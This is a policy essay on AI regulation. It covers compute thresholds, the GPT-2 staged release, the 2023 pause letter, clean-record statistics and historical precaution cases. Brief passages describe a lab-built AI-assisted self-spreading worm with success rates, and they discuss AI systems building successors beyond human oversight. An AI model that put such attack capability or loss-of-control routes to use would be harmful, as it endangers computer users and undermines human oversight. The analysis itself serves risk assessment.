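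A threshold that covers many models is not necessarily too strict. In the example above, testing 165 models would cost $825 million. If only one of them was dangerous and testing prevented half of its $10 billion harm, testing would save $5 billion. The regulator's capacity may be a bigger problem than the expense, as Kumar and Manning warn. An office with enough staff to study 20 safety reports closely may only be able to skim 165, and could miss the dangerous model.

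### Why a fixed line errs in both directions

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If training efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take a twenty-seventh as much, or about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, in three years. A developer could then match the first models above the European threshold without being subject to the systemic-risk duties.

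Whether the threshold also catches too many models depends on its purpose. One view is that danger begins at a fixed level of ability. If 10²⁵ FLOP was the right threshold at the start, a competently trained model above it in 2028 is at least as capable as the early ones, so a regulator who wanted the early ones tested should want the later one tested too. On this view, few models on the growing list are there by mistake, and the real failure is that it leaves out smaller models that belong on it.

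The other view is that the threshold should pick out the frontier, where nobody yet knows what models can do. But a fixed threshold will catch more and more models that are ordinary by the standards of their day. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that three models will exceed 10²⁸ FLOP, a thousand times the European threshold of 10²⁵, by the end of 2028. A new model just above 10²⁵ would then resemble others that people had used and tested for years, and the burden of the duties might well outweigh their benefits.

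The AI Act leans towards the frontier view. Under Article 51, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the Commission should amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". But Article 51 lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for an amendment. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given ability with less computation, which is an argument for lowering the threshold.

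Both errors had appeared by early 2025. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told Out-Law that large numbers of models had probably passed the threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. Raising the threshold would capture fewer models unnecessarily, but it would also miss more of the frontier models trained with less compute.

Computation at the time of use makes training-compute thresholds even less reliable. A model can often do better if it reasons at length before answering, or makes many attempts and keeps the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers straight away, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it reasons longer or makes repeated attempts. Neither the European nor the American threshold counts this computation. It adds to the cost of every answer,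 which is expensive for a service with millions of users, but an attacker who needs only a few good answers could probably afford it.

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, also expect training compute to become a poor guide to risk, because developers are getting better at making small specialised models and at training small models on the output of large ones. They want the AI Office to reconsider compute thresholds altogether. Amazon and Microsoft were among the supporters of their project and would have an interest in lighter rules, though this argument could just as easily lead to stricter ones.

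### Revising the European threshold

The AI Act has remedies for both false alarms and missed models. If a model is above the threshold, its provider can argue that the model "exceptionally does not present systemic risks". If a model below the threshold seems as capable as those above it, the Commission can designate it as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Both remedies work one model at a time and rely on the capability evidence that the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary at the first stage.

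The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which lets it amend certain details of a law without passing a new one. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and other experts supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already lets providers contest the presumption, so these experts probably wanted a clearer procedure for doing so.

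The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but set aside work on the other criteria for systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that two months later the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, even though tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months.

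By late 2026 the threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP, although the AI Office's own spokesman had said it should change over time. The EU had amended other parts of the Act in July, mostly to give companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk uses of AI, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendments did not suspend or postpone the duties on general-purpose models. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about safety and security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

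The burden on French and German companies matters, but it isn't evidence about danger. The AI Office is well placed to get that evidence because every provider with a model above the threshold has to test it. Kumar and Manning's median forecast puts 84 of the 165 models in 2028 between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. If good tests keep showing that those models are well below any worrying level of ability, the Commission could raise the threshold tenfold and roughly halve the list. If some of them turn out to be dangerous, it would have a strong reason to keep the threshold where it is and look harder at models just below it.

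### Thresholds that move

A regulator could tie the threshold to the largest existing model instead of revising a fixed number every few years. In Kumar and Manning's version, the threshold would be reset every three months to a tenth of the computation used by the largest model at that time, and extra duties would apply to any new model that reached it. Their median forecast is that the number of qualifying models would stay nearly flat, at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028.

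The 165 models above the European line are a running total, so they can't be compared directly with these 15 or so. Over the same four years, the moving threshold would catch about 60 new models and the fixed one about 142. That is still a large difference, and the moving threshold's steady workload would help a regulator plan.

The disadvantage is that a moving threshold can exempt models that are just as dangerous as before. The largest model of 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, trained with an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If someone trains a model with 10²⁸ FLOP, the threshold rises to 10²⁷, and another developer could then use almost 20 times Gemini Ultra's compute without any extra duties. This is reasonable if society has learned to cope with such models by then. But if a model of that size can help an amateur make a weapon, a larger one elsewhere doesn't make it safer. Developers would also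 find it harder to plan, because whether the duties applied to their model would depend on what their rivals had just trained, and a rival might keep its largest model secret.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that an earlier draft also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations *in 2024*. Under that rule, the computation needed to qualify would have fallen each year as training became more efficient, and the list of covered models would have grown much faster. The rule would also have required benchmarks to decide which models were equivalent, losing much of the simplicity that makes compute thresholds attractive. The legislature dropped this wording from the final bill,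 which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. In his veto message, he questioned whether regulation should depend on cost and computation at all, rather than on a system's actual risks.

### Caps on training

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, have drafted an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of runs above 10²². The cap is a tenth of the European threshold, which only triggers duties. In Kumar and Manning's data, 19 notable models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2023, including GPT-4, which a 2023 open letter used as the limit for its proposed pause.

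The MIRI researchers based their limits mainly on what would be safe, and less on what governments would currently accept. Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligent system would require, so they want a wide margin below any level that might be enough. Efficiency gains would shrink that margin. If training efficiency triples each year, a tenfold margin lasts just over two years. The draft would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient, which the European and American rules do not restrict.

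The cap looks far too strict given that people have used models above 10²⁴ FLOP for years without a catastrophe. But the draft would let people keep using existing models, so its supporters need to show that further training has a real chance of leading to a system that nobody can control, not that existing models are dangerous. If losing control would mean human extinction, even a small probability could justify a very expensive ban, though nobody can measure that probability. The cap would also be unusually hard to correct, because it forbids training the larger models that could show whether it was needed.

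## Early AI restrictions judged in hindsight

OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 and withheld the full version for nine months. People have since used far stronger models, so we can now compare what OpenAI feared with what happened. The pause in AI training that thousands of people called for in March 2023 is harder to judge, because developers ignored the call.

### The staged release of GPT-2

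OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening passage, it could continue in the same style for a page or more. But getting a good result often took several attempts, and the model sometimes described fires burning under water.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four ways people might misuse such models: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing. The company therefore published only a much smaller version of its model and withheld the full model, its training code and its data. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that some other researchers could build a similar model, but hoped that few organisations would do so at first,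 giving the field more time to discuss the consequences.

In May, OpenAI turned this into a "staged release", in which it would publish larger and larger versions and study the effects of each one before the next:

| 2019 | Parameters | Situation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | OpenAI feared four kinds of misuse |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a model this capable |
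| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Other developers had released larger models |

OpenAI gave outside researchers early access to study the risks. A team at Cornell University found that 72 per cent of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI said in August that such results made it more cautious, and that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could still change its plan to release the full model.

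Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, but OpenAI reported in November 2019 that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then, readers in a Cornell survey had rated the credibility of text from the three larger versions of GPT-2. The scores, from the smallest of the three to the full model, were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. Because the full model scored only 0.19 higher than the next largest, OpenAI was more willing to release it.

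The credibility scores are better evidence for the release than the lack of observed misuse, because they measure how much the full model would add to what people could already download. OpenAI couldn't see what people did with the smaller versions on their own computers, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Its detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, a rate OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone.

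### Replications and critics

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, published a day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019) estimated that training a copy would cost about $50,000 in rented computing, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Howard, who had helped develop some of the techniques behind such models, expected a replication to take at least a couple of months and welcomed the delay. But he thought the most likely attacker was a foreign government, which could easily find $100,000, while many of the people who might build defences could not. He concluded that he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model.

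In terms of the break-even rule, withholding GPT-2 prevented only a small share of the harm that well-funded attackers could do. It could prevent a larger share of the harm from spammers and pranksters, at least until someone published a copy.

In August 2019, two master's students at Brown University released a replication of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues say that the computing was worth about $50,000 and that the students had no previous experience with language models. They argue that many others could do the same, and that large language models were the best available tool for countering machine-written text.

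Copying GPT-2 was cheap, but it took skill and patience. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, an account of another attempt, describes undocumented problems with Google's specialised chips that only trial and error could solve. The students' release came six months after OpenAI's announcement, which is also some evidence that the work wasn't trivial.

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports other researchers' reactions. Vanya Cohen, one of the two students, said withholding the model did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow replication. Chip Huyen of the chipmaker Nvidia thought the staged release wasn't particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, though it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran an institute that had adopted a staged release for its own model, Grover, applauded the intention but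 questioned the fanfare.

The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* partly blames OpenAI for the fanfare over GPT-2, because the company's email to journalists covered both the model and the general ethics of releasing models. OpenAI's representatives had said they were more worried about text generators in general than about GPT-2, but many readers concluded that GPT-2 itself was too dangerous to release. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defends the decision to withhold the full model, arguing that AI research can't progress sustainably unless developers consider how people will misuse what they release.

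### Clark's verdict in 2024

Jack Clark was OpenAI's policy director during the staged release and later co-founded Anthropic. In *Import AI 375*, he looked back after five years and concluded that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly much later and with significantly better models. He also thought the effects had been less serious than OpenAI expected. The most disruptive use, which OpenAI hadn't listed, was filling the internet with low-grade text to make money.

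The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* states that the feared harms "never materialized". This is compatible with Clark's account of the years after November 2019, because The Decoder is describing the months before. GPT-2 itself did little visible damage, but its successors caused some of the harms OpenAI had feared.

Clark blames the error partly on asking what a malicious organisation as skilled as OpenAI could do with the model, when very few such organisations exist. Misuse became common only after developers built interfaces that anyone could use. He also regrets that OpenAI ran too few experiments. It had compared synthetic news articles with real ones, but had no similar evidence for its claim about impersonation.

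His strongest criticism is the lack of experiments, because it concerns what OpenAI knew in February 2019. The late arrival of the harm shows that the danger was smaller than OpenAI feared, but it doesn't show that the precaution was unreasonable.

Clark also suspects that the slow release encouraged people to copy the model because they wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. The students at Brown said they built their copy because OpenAI refused to release its largest model, which supports Clark's suspicion. Clark also lists Grover, but it is a poor example because its makers followed OpenAI's lead and held back their own largest versions.

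Clark's last argument is that nobody can control a technology whose cost falls more than a hundredfold in five years. He cites a public estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and his own rough calculation for 2024 is $250. Willison (2024) noted in May of that year that training the smallest version took only 90 minutes and $20.

This is a good argument against trying to control GPT-2 permanently, but OpenAI held the model back for only nine months. A 200-fold fall over five years is just under threefold a year. At that rate, the cost would have fallen from $50,000 to about $23,000 during the staged release, which hardly changes who can afford a copy.

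### Was the staged release too strict?

The delay was short, and researchers could use smaller versions from the first day, so the restriction didn't need much evidence to justify it. It also let OpenAI test a procedure before anyone had a model that clearly needed one. Clark said in 2019 that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI would have to create them if none existed. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which OpenAI belonged to, agreed that the experiment was useful because it revealed how many details people must get right when deciding what to publish.

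The last three months of the delay are harder to defend as a safety measure. By the end of August anyone could download the students' version, so withholding OpenAI's own could prevent very little. OpenAI acknowledged in November that larger models were already available, and said it had kept to its schedule to provide a test case of a full staged release. That may have been worthwhile as practice for later releases.

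If a developer warns of a danger that doesn't appear, people may take its later warnings less seriously. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to eleven partners and more than 40 other organisations to find and fix security flaws. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* that the company offered a model of the same class to everyone two months later. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI developers, calls this a repeat of the GPT-2 routine in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* and says that Anthropic "played the media like a fiddle".

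But Anthropic had much better evidence in 2026 than OpenAI had in 2019. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. These are Anthropic's own figures, but outsiders had noticed a similar trend. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain Linux, said the AI-written security reports he received had suddenly stopped being junk.

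The June release doesn't show that the April restriction was unnecessary. Anthropic had said from the start that it would offer such models widely once it had developed safeguards, and the public version came with very strict filters. Marcus would have a stronger case if he could show that defenders fixed few important flaws in those two months, or that attackers could already find the same flaws with other tools.

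### What Clark says in 2026

In 2024, Clark wrote that he increasingly disagreed with proposals such as licensing AI developers or halting AI development worldwide. He feared that governments would never give up the powers these measures would give them. But he acknowledged that significant regulation might become necessary if models kept improving as he expected.

Clark (2026) now sounds more worried. In *Import AI 455*, he estimates a chance of over 60 per cent that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He told Axios, in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that if anything the trend would speed up. He warns that methods for making models safe may fail when models become much smarter than their supervisors, and that small errors could accumulate. If a method preserves 99.9 per cent of what matters each time a system builds its successor,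 about 95 per cent remains after 50 generations and 61 per cent after 500.

In *Import AI 467*, Clark discusses a statement in which more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways to deliberately pace AI progress. He adds that some levels of intelligence may be "for now, too dangerous to reach for".

Clark concluded from GPT-2 that people who understand a technology can often predict what will happen, but rarely when or how badly. This is a reason to take the danger he describes more seriously than the date he gives. He also reports evidence against that date. When researchers gave AI agents the questions from two unpublished papers, the agents handled the engineering well, but the papers' human authors rejected the results as unoriginal.

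### The call for a pause in March 2023

About a week after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signatories wanted the laboratories to use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit.

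No major developer adopted the six-month pause proposed in the March 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments", so we can only guess what it would have achieved. The pause would have ended in September 2023, when Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. Some of the planning that the signatories wanted happened anyway, though each company wrote its own rules and didn't need outside approval.

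Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's paper on if-then commitments and now works at Anthropic, has since argued that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse on the merits than a later one. He would have preferred a pause at about the point where the first Responsible Scaling Policy implied one. He thinks pausing in 2023 would have deprived researchers of many opportunities to learn how to make AI safe, while doing almost nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

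Later measurements support his claim that 2023 was early. METR estimates the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, at which a model fails half the time. Clark gives METR's figures as about four minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model he lists from early 2026. If researchers can learn more about dangerous behaviour from models that work alone for hours, a month's pause is worth more now than it was in 2023. But people only found out that the next models were manageable because developers trained them. Nobody could have been sure of that in March 2023, and the signatories' case rested partly on that uncertainty.

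Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, agrees that a short pause would not have been useful on its own. He would have supported one mainly because it would have made later pauses much more likely. Ideally, he would have halted progress at roughly the level of ability he expects models to reach in early 2027. Since governments are far from agreeing on that, he thinks the right position now is to stop as soon as possible.

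Karnofsky and Habryka therefore disagree more about politics than about the models of 2023. Suppose the pause would have cost $20 billion, and a well-timed later pause would be worth $2 trillion. The early pause would pay for itself if it raised the chance of the later one by more than one percentage point. If people remembered it as a false alarm, it could lower that chance, and the expected loss would then exceed $20 billion.

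Nobody has measured this effect, and the evidence from GPT-2 is mixed. Grover's makers and the company Hugging Face followed OpenAI's example within months. But The Decoder reports that staged release didn't catch on, because developers preferred to add safeguards and then release their models. Some developers paused training in 2026 without a precedent from 2023, though an earlier pause might have made theirs easier.

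### What a clean record proves

People often judge old warnings by pointing out that nothing terrible has happened since. The absence of disaster is evidence, and we can calculate how strong it is.

Suppose a disaster has the same probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that all of them pass without a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5 per cent:

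(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The "rule of three" gives the 95 per cent upper limit on the probability. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

If a trial is one model in public use for one year, then 20 models used for two years each without a disaster make 40 trials, or model-years. The upper limit is then 3/40, or 7.5 per cent a year for each model. Few people would accept a risk that high from a power station. Lowering the upper limit to 0.4 per cent, the break-even probability of the $2 billion rule, would take 750 model-years without a disaster.

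The record counts heavily against a risk as high as 7.5 per cent, because 40 quiet model-years would then have only about a 4 per cent chance of happening. If the risk were 0.4 per cent, they would have an 85 per cent chance, so the record does little to distinguish that risk from zero. Someone who thought beforehand that the two were equally likely should now put the chance of zero at 54 per cent.

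The trials are also less independent than they look. If a disaster depends mainly on a capable group deciding to attack, then 20 similar models in the same year are close to a single trial, because the group needs only one of them. Two years without a disaster would then count as two trials. The 3/n shortcut doesn't work for so few trials, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 78 per cent on the chance of a disaster each year.

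Whatever the number of trials, the record covers only harm that somebody noticed, and only models with whatever safeguards they had.

### Why weaker models say little about stronger ones

The rule of three assumes that p stays the same, which is the assumption AI development most obviously breaks. If models like Claude Opus 4.6 went 1,000 model-years without an incident, the upper limit on p for such models would be 0.3 per cent a year. But Opus 4.6 almost never turned a Firefox flaw into a working attack, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times, so we would learn very little from those years about the risk of releasing Mythos Preview to everyone.

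GPT-2's harmless release is good evidence about models that write passable text but lose track of the subject, but almost none about models that can work alone for hours, because those could cause harm in ways that GPT-2 could not.

A record of harms from earlier AI models is more useful if it includes small harms as well as disasters. For example, if losses from AI-assisted fraud grew steadily with each generation of models, researchers could use the trend to estimate losses from the next generation. If they counted only catastrophes, the record would be empty until the first one happened, whether the risk was flat or rising quickly.

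### Open-weight models as a comparison

We can't observe the same world without a restriction, so the best way to judge whether it mattered is to see what happens when someone else offers the same ability freely. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models reach similar ability about four months after the best models. Even if a company puts strict filters on its own model, after that lag anyone can download a similar one and remove its safeguards. If harm then rises, the filters had probably been preventing it, but if it doesn't, they may have been preventing very little.

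The students' version of GPT-2 had been public for more than two months when OpenAI reported in November that it still had no strong evidence of misuse. This suggests that withholding the official version hadn't prevented much misuse, although two months is a short time and OpenAI could see little of how people used the model.

Images may be different. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the model itself. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that someone leaked the model's parameters after 12 days. Clark writes that abuse of synthetic images rose as tools such as Stable Diffusion became easy to use. Harm did follow open release, but Clark attributes it to simple interfaces, and 12 days is too short to tell how much harm the hosted stage had been preventing.

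In 2026, researchers from the University of Toronto and other institutions used an open-weight model from the previous year to build a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself. According to Clark, the worm found flaws about 80 per cent of the time, exploited 53 per cent of those, and then copied itself in 88 per cent of cases. Multiplying these gives a success rate of about 37 per cent for the whole attack. The model ran on a single chip, so no company could have cut off access. This was a laboratory demonstration, but it shows that filters on private models can no longer do much to stop attacks at this level. If such worms remain rare, attackers probably lack something other than a capable model, such as the software the researchers built around theirs.

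The comparison has several flaws. The four-month gap is an average for general ability, and the gap for a specific danger may be much longer. An open-weight model might match a private one at mathematics but be far worse at virology, because its developer left dangerous research out of the training data. Serious attacks can also take longer than four months to prepare. And when someone runs a model on their own computer, no company keeps a record of the conversation, so investigators may never learn that AI was involved.

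The most awkward problem is that defenders can use the four months too. Suppose Anthropic's partners use Mythos Preview to fix 1,000 flaws before an open-weight model is good enough to find them. When that model arrives, no harm follows, and the restriction looks pointless because it worked. Researchers could partly check for this by looking at whether attackers later tried to exploit the fixed flaws. They could also look separately at dangers where a few months of warning help defenders very little, since a lack of harm after an open release is better evidence there that the restriction was unnecessary.

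The gap between private and open-weight models also limits what a restriction can achieve. If an open-weight model will match a private one in four months, two years of filters on the private model keep that level of ability from attackers for only the first four months. A developer that keeps improving its private model can still keep each new ability from attackers, but only for about four months.

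### Forecasts of harm and forecasts of ability

OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 came years before the harm did, but forecasts of AI capabilities have tended to be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting. In 2026 it concluded from recent test results that its median expert was probably underestimating progress substantially.

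Forecasters can predict that an ability will arrive later than it does and still predict harm from it too early, because harm requires more than a capable model. Someone must also want to cause it, know how to use the model and get past any defences. In the 2025 laboratory trial, for example, novices got little measurable help from very capable models.

Specialists' forecasts can be a poor guide to when a constraint should start. A government that acts when they expect serious harm may be years early, as OpenAI was, and a dangerous ability may exist before the date they expect it. A safer approach is to tie the constraint to frequent measurements of what models can do and how easily ordinary people can use them.

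The evidence that people expect AI harms sooner than they occur is much weaker than the evidence that they expect AI abilities later than they arrive. In 2019 OpenAI said it could imagine four misuses but gave no dates or probabilities, so nobody can score its forecast properly. In 2024 Clark judged that the effects had been mild, but two years later Bengio and colleagues described AI-assisted fraud and blackmail as well documented. A warning may also look premature because it led developers to add safeguards.

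Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to score, because a decade without one would barely count against a specialist who puts the risk at 1 per cent a year. Evaluators would learn more by asking that specialist to predict smaller harms, such as next year's losses from AI-assisted fraud, and checking the predictions every year.

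## Precaution in medicine, genetic engineering and environmental law

Few warnings about AI are old enough to check. Regulators of food, chemicals and medicines have acted on uncertain warnings for more than half a century, and scientists have since worked out whether many of those dangers were real.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) is a history of hazards that governments were slow to act on, such as asbestos, which had its first credible warning in 1898. The editors also asked industry representatives for cases of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged.

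Critics of regulation had published many alleged false alarms elsewhere. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for a second volume in 2013, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 of them from books, articles, websites and interviews. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. For each case they checked reviews by international scientific panels first, then national reviews, then journal articles. They usually rejected a case if the reviews disagreed.

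| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Nobody regulated the risk | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics ignored other risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers. Their count of four false alarms among 88 alleged cases is weak evidence for this, because they checked a list of critics' complaints and not a sample of precautionary rules. The count measures how reliable the critics' examples were, not how many rules are needless, since the list leaves out needless rules that nobody complained about and sound rules that nobody disputed.

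The share of false alarms also depends heavily on the 32 unsettled cases. Excluding the 24 cases in the three categories below them in the table leaves 64. Of these, 6 per cent are false alarms if all the unsettled risks turn out to be real, and 56 per cent if none do.

The definition also ignores cost, which is a bigger problem. If a government spent billions to remove a tiny but real hazard, Hansen and Tickner would classify the case as a real risk, although critics object to such rules as much as to rules against imaginary dangers. The American National Academies point out that real problems are rarely as simple as whether a substance is dangerous or harmless.

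Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that an earlier version of Hansen and Tickner's study counted risks as real when nobody had shown any harm, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values. Such criteria could make a non-existent risk look real, which might explain why the study found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could try.

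Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used a better list of cases. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher had already compiled, rather than examples critics had picked to make a point. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, a false-alarm rate of 42 per cent. Regulators did not act on all of these public warnings, so the figure isn't directly comparable with four in 88.

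Even 42 per cent would not show that regulators are too cautious, since the $2 billion AI rule covers its cost if it is needed once in 250 times. Talbot Page made a similar argument in 1978. As the National Academies summarise it, a reasonable doubt about safety may justify regulation when the possible harm is many times greater than the benefits.

### Needless measures that were reasonable at the time

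Two of the four false alarms that Hansen and Tickner accepted are unlike AI constraints. In one, American officials encouraged farmers to plant extra maize because they expected a crop disease to do as much damage as it had the year before. In the other, the government tried to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu. The swine flu case is still useful because the records show what officials knew and when.

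In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu strain that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. As far as experts knew, a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to produce vaccine for everyone. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion and killed about 33,000 people there. If vaccination would have halved the economic cost of a similar pandemic, the spending was justified as long as the chance of one was above about 7 per cent, even if we put no further value on the lives saved. It was reasonable to think the chance was higher.

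The case for continuing was weaker. British researchers concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely after they infected six volunteers with the virus and only four developed symptoms, all minor. A study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. The programme's scientists reportedly knew about the British results but went ahead. The epidemic never came, and about 40 million Americans had been vaccinated when officials suspended the programme over a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The syndrome affected roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others.

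One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. This would have kept the option of vaccinating everyone without exposing them to side effects in the meantime. But waiting for evidence is useful only if people can still act once it arrives, and other officials reasonably thought distribution would take too long. In the 1957 pandemic, only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the massive outbreaks.

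The case of saccharin, an artificial sweetener, is closer to AI. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on it because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism in rats probably doesn't apply to humans. Hansen and Tickner argue that nobody could have known this in 1977, and a label was a mild response to evidence of cancer. But Congress didn't remove the requirement until 2000, 23 years later.

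The fourth case is food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill germs and pests. American regulators allowed it for some foods in 1963. They withdrew permission for canned bacon in 1968, after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and approved no new uses for many years. A World Health Organization review in 1981 found the food safe at ordinary doses, and the regulators allowed irradiated spices two years later. Many shoppers still refused to buy irradiated food, so lifting a restriction does not always end all of its effects.

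The case of nitrites in bacon shows that whether a precaution is too conservative can depend on which measure regulators choose. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites can form cancer-causing chemicals in the body, but nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. Instead of banning them, the Department of Agriculture made producers use less and add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the cancer-causing chemicals. Critics still listed the case as an unfounded scare, but the concern was real and the measure regulators chose was cheap. A ban might well have been over-conservative.

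### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. They worried that a harmless microbe might become resistant to antibiotics, produce a toxin or cause cancer. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had given up a plan to put genes from a tumour virus into bacteria, and was shocked to learn that other scientists wanted to do the same.

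In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. These included adding genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins to bacteria, and joining bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says that all scientists observed it, although many protested.

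The moratorium lasted only until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, with lawyers, journalists and officials. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, recall that the participants had little data to base a judgement on. The participants decided that research should resume under strict guidelines, despite opposition from some prominent scientists.

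The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, issued its guidelines in June 1976. They required more protection for experiments that seemed riskier. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to sealed laboratories (P4). Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that no more than one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines banned a few experiments, including the cloning of genes for potent toxins.

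Scientists then tested the assumptions behind the rules. Most experiments used K-12, a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that laboratories had grown for decades. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review the evidence. K-12 had lost several traits that a bacterium needs to cause disease, and when volunteers swallowed it, it usually disappeared from their bodies within days. The specialists concluded that adding foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn it into an epidemic pathogen. The NIH cited such evidence when it revised its guidelines at the end of 1978, lowering the containment required for many experiments and exempting others.

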